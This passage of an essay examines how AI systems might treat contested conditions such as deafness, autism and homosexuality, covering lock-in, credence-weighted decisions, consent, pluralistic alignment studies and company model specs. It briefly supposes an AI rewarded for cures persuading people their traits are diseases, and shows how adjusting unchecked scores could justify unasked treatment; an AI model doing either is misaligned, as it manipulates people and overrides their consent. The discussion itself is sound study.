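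A chatbot can do more damage by leaving out information than by choosing the wrong word, because people who would notice an insult can't easily tell that a treatment went unmentioned. Suppose a deaf man asks whether anything could help him hear, and the chatbot tells him that deafness is a difference and not a defect. He may agree, but he still needs to know that a gene therapy exists for one inherited form and that a genetic test would show whether he has it. Similarly, the parents of a boy who bites his hands until they bleed need to hear about treatments for self-injury.

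A company therefore can't assume that avoiding medical language is the cautious choice. People can usually ignore an unwanted lecture about therapy, but someone in pain can't ask for a drug they never learn about. The balance is different when an AI picks research targets, because people can't ignore the lack of communication aids that they needed and nobody developed.

### How a judgment becomes hard to reverse

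Lock-in occurs when later decisions depend so much on an early judgment that it is hard to change, even if it was wrong. Suppose 55% of human writing about a condition calls it a disorder, and a popular AI therefore tells everyone that the condition is a disorder. If the AI soon produces half of all new writing about the condition, the share of new writing that calls it a disorder rises to 77.5%, although no human has changed their mind. If another AI were trained on the new writing, its training data would make the question look much closer to settled than it is. The same would happen in reverse if 55% had called the condition a harmless difference.

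People would change their minds too. Doctors who relied on the AI would diagnose the condition more often, so it would appear increasingly common in studies that count diagnoses. Researchers would look for its causes because the AI had ranked it highly, and within ten years there might be hundreds of papers on its genetics and very few on living well with it. An AI could then truthfully report little evidence for support services. Members of the public who had learned about the condition from chatbots would take part in the next survey of disability weights, and the AI would treat their answers as independent confirmation of its ranking.

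Smaller versions of this already happen. According to *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Dutch researchers used the international weights to place their own on the scale, so the link between their weights and death came from the earlier surveys. The original hearing surveys had no category for moderately severe loss. *Hearing Loss Prevalence, Years Lived With Disability, and Hearing Aid Use* explains that researchers later created one and gave it the average of the weights for the categories on either side. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but someone who finds the resulting numbers in a later paper could easily mistake them for new evidence.

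AI systems won't necessarily lock in one account of disease. Rival models may disagree, countries may use different models, and people with a condition can keep writing about their own lives. Lock-in becomes much more likely if most companies train their models on one another's output, or if treatment leaves few people with the condition to object.

If American psychiatrists had relied on a system like this in 1955, its records about gay men would have come largely from clinics, because contented gay men had no reason to see a psychiatrist and good reason to hide. The system would have found a strong link between homosexuality and distress. Evelyn Hooker cast doubt on that link by testing gay men who were not patients. But an AI that funded studies according to how much illness they might cure would probably not have funded hers, because it offered no treatment.

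A public survey would not have corrected the classification of homosexuality as a disorder. If researchers in 1970 had described a man who is attracted to men, is cut off from his family and fears losing his job, and had asked Americans whether he or a man with mild asthma was healthier, many would probably have chosen the man with asthma. The description would have been accurate for many gay men, just as the phrase about isolation is accurate for many deaf people, and the survey answers would have given homosexuality a disability weight.

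In 1973 the activists who wanted homosexuality removed from psychiatry's list of disorders knew whom to persuade. They could interrupt psychiatrists' meetings, and Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist, could agree to meet them. If psychiatrists had taken their diagnoses from an AI, the activists would have had to persuade the company that trained it. The company could have replied that its model's answers matched the journals and the views of doctors and the public. But the model might have shaped all three, because researchers, doctors and the public had been consulting it for years.

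A capable AI that read Hooker's paper in 1957 might have realised that psychiatrists had been drawing conclusions about all gay men from their own patients, and it could have told every psychiatrist in the country that week. They might then have changed the diagnostic manual more than a decade earlier than they did. But if psychiatrists of the time had written the criteria for grading the AI's answers, training would have penalised it for saying that homosexuality was not an illness, and it would have learned to stop saying so.

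## Rules an AI could follow while people disagree

If training can teach an AI to repeat a mistaken diagnosis, letting it treat everyone with that diagnosis would be reckless. But an AI can't wait for philosophers to agree on what a disease is, because people are asking for help now. It needs rules that give tolerable results whichever account of disease is right.

### Act only where the theories agree

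A cautious AI could treat a condition only if every serious theory supports treating it. Malaria, tuberculosis, gangrene and epileptic seizures easily pass this test. Deafness, autism, grief and ageing fail it, because some theories count each one as a disorder and others don't.

An AI that followed this rule would seldom do anything that a reasonable critic could call an attack on who people are, but it would leave a great deal of suffering untreated. As a rough guide, an AI that required 80% agreement in every group in the Finnish survey would treat only 12 of the 60 conditions. It would not treat even severe depression, because only 75% of the public called depression a disease. The survey measured agreement among people, but requiring agreement among theories raises the same problem, because a single theory on which mental disorders don't exist would remove every mental condition from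 the list.

A defender of the rule can reply that the theories only need to agree on what to do. Boorse, Wakefield and Barnes would all let a doctor treat a depressed woman who asks for help, whatever they called her condition. If the rule covers actions instead of labels, it permits most treatment that adults request and forbids most treatment of contested conditions when the patient hasn't asked for it.

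That rule is much better, but people can agree and still be wrong. In 1960 it would have protected gay men only if someone had counted them among the people who had to agree.

### Weigh the theories by credence

An AI could also treat doubt about values the way a doctor treats doubt about facts. A doctor who is 60% sure that an infection is bacterial considers how much an antibiotic would help if she is right and how much harm it would do if she is wrong. Philosophers call being unsure which moral view is correct "moral uncertainty", and they call someone's confidence in a view, measured from 0 to 1, "credence".

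Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 that a condition is a disorder and 0.4 that it is a mere difference. It gives each action a score under each view, with 0 for doing nothing.

| Action | If it is a disorder | If it is a mere difference | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from everyone, unasked | +10 | −30 | −6 |
| Treat those who ask | +8 | −1 | +4.4 |

The AI calculates each option's expected value by multiplying each score by its credence in that view and adding the results. For unasked removal this gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and for treatment on request 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.4. Treatment on request scores +8 rather than +10 if the condition is something to fix, because some people who would benefit never ask. It scores −1 if the condition is a mere difference, because having a treatment available puts some pressure on people who don't want it.

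If p is the credence that the condition is a disorder, removing it unasked scores higher than treating it on request only when 10p − 30(1 − p) is greater than 8p − (1 − p). That requires p to be above 29/31, or about 0.94. Treatment on request scores higher than doing nothing whenever p is above 1/9, or about 0.11. On these scores, the AI doesn't need a precise credence, because treatment on request is the best choice for any p between about 0.11 and 0.94.

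The scores matter more. Suppose the AI thinks that wrongly removing a mere difference is only as bad as curing a disorder is good, so it changes −30 to −10, and that half the people who would benefit will never ask, so it changes +8 to +4. Unasked removal then scores the same as removal on request at a credence of 0.6. Someone who wanted the AI to remove the condition from everyone could get that result by adjusting two numbers that few people would ever check.

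Some of the numbers could come from evidence. People who have tried a treatment could report how much better or worse their lives became. The credence could come from a panel that includes people with the condition, or from how often experts later withdrew similar diagnoses. The −30 is the hardest to estimate, because no ethical researcher would treat people against their will to find out how much they minded. The closest evidence comes from people whose doctors or parents treated them without asking, and who later objected.

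The scores also depend on what the AI includes in them. Most of us think it is wrong to operate on a competent woman who has refused, even if she certainly has a tumour. Anyone who gives that wrong heavy weight would score unasked removal as negative in both columns, and then no level of credence could justify removal.

The two views may not even share a scale. A person who thinks the condition is a disorder may count years of good life, while a person who thinks it is a difference may care mainly about rights or respect, and nobody knows how many good years equal one violated right. If the AI measures the stakes of each view on that view's own scale, an extreme view can determine the decision even when the AI thinks it is unlikely to be right. For example, if removing the condition unasked scores −10,000 under one view, a credence of only 0.01 in that view lowers the expected value of removal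 by 100.

The AI could prevent this by rescaling each view's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every view. In the example, that lowers the threshold for unasked removal from 0.94 to about 0.83. But rescaling discards information, because someone who thinks removal would be a catastrophe believes that more is at stake. Treatment on request wins at a credence of 0.6 with either method, and that agreement supports it better than the figure of 4.4 does.

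### Prefer reversible steps and changes to the surroundings

An AI that can't be sure of its values can at least try to choose changes that people can undo. It could prefer a drug that wears off to gene editing, and prefer a change to the surroundings to both, such as replacing the hand dryer in a college toilet with paper towels. If that turns out to be a mistake, the college can bring back the dryer. Reversible steps also produce evidence about what people want and make an early judgment less likely to become permanent.

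The objection is that waiting can have irreversible effects too. A deaf baby who waits for a treatment may pass the age at which it works best, and someone who is dying may not survive the delay. Suppose an AI found a drug that slowed ageing and would prevent 100,000 deaths a year in one country. If the government withheld it for five years while deciding whether old age is a disease, half a million people would die who might have lived.

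When in doubt, the AI should therefore compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting, rather than wait by default. For the ageing drug, this favours offering it soon to old people who want it, since they lose little by taking a drug they can stop. For a baby, both acting and waiting cause permanent losses, so the rule doesn't settle the choice, but it does favour keeping more options open in the meantime, such as by teaching the baby sign language.

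A treatment can also have lasting effects on someone's life even if its effects on the body are reversible. A man who takes a daily tablet that makes him more sociable might change jobs, marry and move to another city. If he stops after three years, his old temperament will return, but stopping won't undo those changes. A trial of a few weeks avoids most of this problem, though it may be too short to show whether he likes being more sociable.

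Changing a person's surroundings is usually safer to try than changing the person, so an AI could favor it when the person would welcome either remedy equally, and otherwise let the person decide which comes first. A woman with a spinal injury who wants to walk shouldn't have to wait until every building in her city has a ramp.

### Offer, do not impose

Most of the rules so far lead to the same practice of treating adults who want treatment and leaving the others alone. Consent has limits when people are very young, under pressure or too ill to decide. A more basic difficulty is that people can only ask for things they can imagine.

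In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer illustrates this with an invented history in which humans serve ants by doing what ants want, as ants understand it. In one version, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know why, because their tasks never required them to study infection. They go on building bridges while the colonies collapse.

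Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom. In one version they study the world in their spare time and identify a fungus, but perform only their usual tasks. In another they may pass on information but not intervene, and they cannot explain infection to an ant. In a third they may act, but only in ways an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse again.

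An AI that only answered requests could miss treatments that people don't know to ask for. Nobody in 1800 asked for antibiotics, and someone who asks an AI for a softer mattress today may have a disease that no doctor has identified. So the AI should be free to investigate causes and offer treatments nobody has thought of.

Humans can also judge an offer much better than ants can. A patient doesn't need to understand how a drug works to know whether she wants to be less tired. This reply covers most of medicine, but it weakens as treatments become stranger. If an AI offered people a new sense, or a different way of caring about their friends, a description of the effects might mean little to anyone who hadn't felt them. Conitzer concedes that, with a lot of effort and help, people might still be able to weigh in on a superintelligent AI's decisions, but he sees no reason to be confident that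 we can understand everything important.

The AI could try to work out what people would want if they understood. In Conitzer's last version, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences does this for the ants and decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from something they can't comprehend. He thinks that if the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

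An AI that treated people based on its guesses about what they would want if they knew better would act as that Council did. It could set aside an autistic woman's refusal by claiming that she would agree if she understood. Such guesses are a very poor reason to treat someone who has said no, but they are a reasonable way to decide what to investigate and offer, since a wrong guess then leads only to some wasted research and an offer that people turn down.

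The AI's rewards matter as well. In another of Conitzer's versions, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the ant colonies. An AI rewarded for the number of conditions it cured could similarly give itself more to cure by persuading people that more of their traits were diseases.

### Represent the range of views

When people disagree about values, an AI could try to reflect the disagreement instead of resolving it. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose hearing parents ask whether their deaf baby should have gene therapy.

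| Form | What the AI does | The parents' question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | It explains why some families accept the therapy and others decline |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user chooses | It advises them as people who want their child to have both speech and signing |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | If 80% of the public favours the therapy, it recommends it to 80% of the parents who ask |

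Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton form for advice, partly because it encourages people to deliberate. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. In 1957 few Americans thought homosexuality was healthy, but Evelyn Hooker's study was suggestive evidence that it was, so an AI following this definition should have mentioned the possibility. The popularity test is more dangerous, because in the American South of the 1850s the view that slaves who ran away were ill might have passed it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add their own restrictions, but then the developers are deciding which views are reasonable.

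The distributional form is useful for predicting how a population would respond to a survey, but it is a bad way to advise parents, because they would get different recommendations by chance. It can also hide large mistakes about minorities. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. If the groups were hearing parents and Deaf adults choosing whether to use gene therapy, the model would attribute each group's views to the other.

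### How well models do on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested all three forms on medical topics, using 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. The Overton test used 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, each with a list of relevant values like health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A program checked how many of those values a model's answer covered.

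The results were poor. Eight standard chat models covered 19% to 39% of the values. When the researchers instructed the models to be pluralistic, they covered 23% to 41%. A more elaborate method, in which one model summarised the answers of several others trained to represent different communities, covered 15% to 25%, less than the simple instruction in every case.

Later methods have raised some of these scores. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) had a model invent six characters with different values and roles for each situation, then summarise their opinions. Coverage reached 44% with one model, but with two others it was lower than without the method. When asked for an answer that reflected a particular value or group, six models gave one 58% to 67% of the time. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) picks the most relevant of 31 values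 for each situation and alters a model's internal activity to bring out each one. Its coverage ranged from 31% to 44%.

Nearly all of these models are small or several years old, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. The measure is also doubtful. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher. One of their situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one", and the answer they praise for its wider coverage mentions religion and cultural taboos as well as the risks. Someone considering this mainly needs to hear that they would depend on dialysis or a transplant for the rest of their life.

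Stronger models seem to mention more of the relevant values, but that doesn't make their decisions more varied. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against her will. They put each dilemma to 12 leading models ten times and to 25 American doctors once. On average, the models' explanations covered 86% of the values on the two sides. But in 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The doctors were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

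It is reasonable to want a model to be consistent, since no patient wants an AI to decide by chance whether to lock her up. The danger is that if one model were used everywhere, it would settle every close case in the same direction. Chandak and colleagues inferred from the decisions how much weight each model gave to four values. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because doctors who re-labelled the dilemmas often disagreed about which values were at stake. These four models would be a worrying choice for applying a rule that depends on respecting refusals.

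The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, so a patient who doubts one model's advice could learn something by asking another company's model. An adviser could also tell her that doctors disagree about her case.

Presenting every view is not enough when an AI has to act, because a surgeon either operates or doesn't. An AI acting for one adult can use the steerable form and adapt to that person's values. An AI dividing a research budget could use something like the distributional form. If 60% of people wanted research on preventing a condition and 40% wanted research on living with it, the AI could split the money accordingly. But people with the condition are usually a small minority, so public opinion would give them little influence over research about themselves. The AI would have to ask them separately, and there is little research to guide it. Wu and Bodhwani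 reviewed 70 papers and found none meeting their criteria that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

### Leave the definition to the public

Some people think the public should keep debating what counts as a disease, and that AI systems should follow the outcome rather than leave the decision to themselves or the companies that build them. Calling someone healthy or sick affects how others treat them and how they see themselves, so a company that settled the question in training would be making a political decision in private.

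The difficulty with this attractive idea is choosing the participants. Suppose the British government asked 100 people, picked at random, to decide whether deafness is a disease. The country has about 90,000 signers, roughly 0.13% of its population, so nearly nine in ten such groups would include none of them. The government could reserve 20 seats for deaf people, but it would then have to divide them between people who grew up signing, people who use implants and people who lost their hearing at 60. Reserving seats for people with profound autism would be even harder, because many of them couldn't follow the debate.

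Even with 20 of the 100 seats, deaf members could lose every vote. The government could limit the damage by restricting what the assembly may decide. The assembly might set the research budget and choose which treatments the health service pays for, but have no say over whether a particular adult must accept treatment or may refuse it. The government could also guarantee the minority a share of the budget for its own priorities. These limits protect people reasonably well, although they mean someone has decided the most important questions before the debate begins.

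The assembly would also take time. If clinics treated nine in ten deaf babies during a five-year debate, very few deaf children would be starting school by the end of it. If clinics treated none, many of those children would be past the best age for treatment. Either policy would partly decide the question before the assembly did, so the public should choose the interim rule first. That rule might let families choose treatment while paying for every deaf child to learn to sign, and set a date for reviewing both.

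### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

For now, the rules that AI systems learn come mostly from the companies that train them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and to care about the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". According to the passages quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should also be even-handed and give balanced information on political disputes.

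OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

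Both companies' principles fit the rule of offering treatment without imposing it, at least for adults asking about their own lives. They help much less with the disputed cases. A mother's purview includes some decisions about her autistic son, but the word "purview" doesn't settle whether she may stop him from flapping his hands. An AI that gives weight to a deaf user's flourishing still needs a view on whether deafness reduces it. In 1960, following professional norms would have led an AI to tell gay men that they were ill, though putting agency first might have led it to help them question the diagnosis.

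Worked examples could fill these gaps. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases, though he finds the document otherwise solid. A few examples about deafness, autism and embryo choice, written with people who disagree about these issues, would be more useful than another general statement about autonomy.

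Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will help defeat ancient diseases and "independently develop and test solutions to mental health crises". They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they think clear rules make sense when mistakes would be very harmful or when there is reason to distrust individual judgment. Permanently changing people's minds or bodies without asking them meets both conditions.

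### One treatment under every rule

Suppose an AI develops a tablet that removes autistic traits in adults. It is safe and works within a week, and the traits return when people stop taking it. Marcus, who is 34 and autistic, asks for it. His sister Leah is also autistic and has never shown any interest in it.

| Rule | Marcus | Leah |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only what every theory calls a disorder | Refuse him | Leave her alone |
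| Act only where the theories agree on the action | Give him the tablet | Leave her alone |
| Weigh the theories, with a credence of 0.6 | Give him the tablet | Leave her alone |
| Prefer reversible steps | Give him a month's supply, and ask whether a quieter office would help | Help her change her surroundings if she wants |
| Offer, do not impose | Give him the tablet | Tell her once that it exists |
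| Represent the range of views | Tell him what people who liked it and people who stopped taking it have said | Tell her the same if she asks |
| Follow public deliberation | Depends on the interim rule | Depends on the interim rule |

Only the rule about labels clearly denies Marcus something he wants, to protect autistic people who could simply decline. No rule in the table gives the AI a reason to put the tablet in Leah's food, unless the AI is more than 94% confident that autism is a disorder or the public has voted for a terrible policy that calls for it. The rules conflict over smaller matters, such as when to volunteer information. If the AI never does, Leah won't learn about a tablet she might have liked, but if it tells every autistic adult about the tablet, some will feel insulted.

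None of this deals with a cousin who can't speak, needs constant care and can't understand the offer. His carers could try the tablet for a short time, but if he seemed calmer, they would still have to judge whether he was happier or only easier to look after.

Marcus may also be asking for the tablet because of pressure from employers, which the table leaves out. Suppose his manager has hinted that he would get a promotion if he took it, and other employers are starting to do the same. Treatment on request then does much more harm to people who don't want it. If its score under the mere-difference view falls from −1 to −10, its expected value falls from 4.4 to 0.8. A law that stopped employers from asking employees to take the tablet could bring the expected value back to 4.4, the same gain as raising the AI's credence that autism is a disorder from 0.6 to 0.8. A parliament could pass that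 law before the tablet went on sale, even if its members disagreed about autism.
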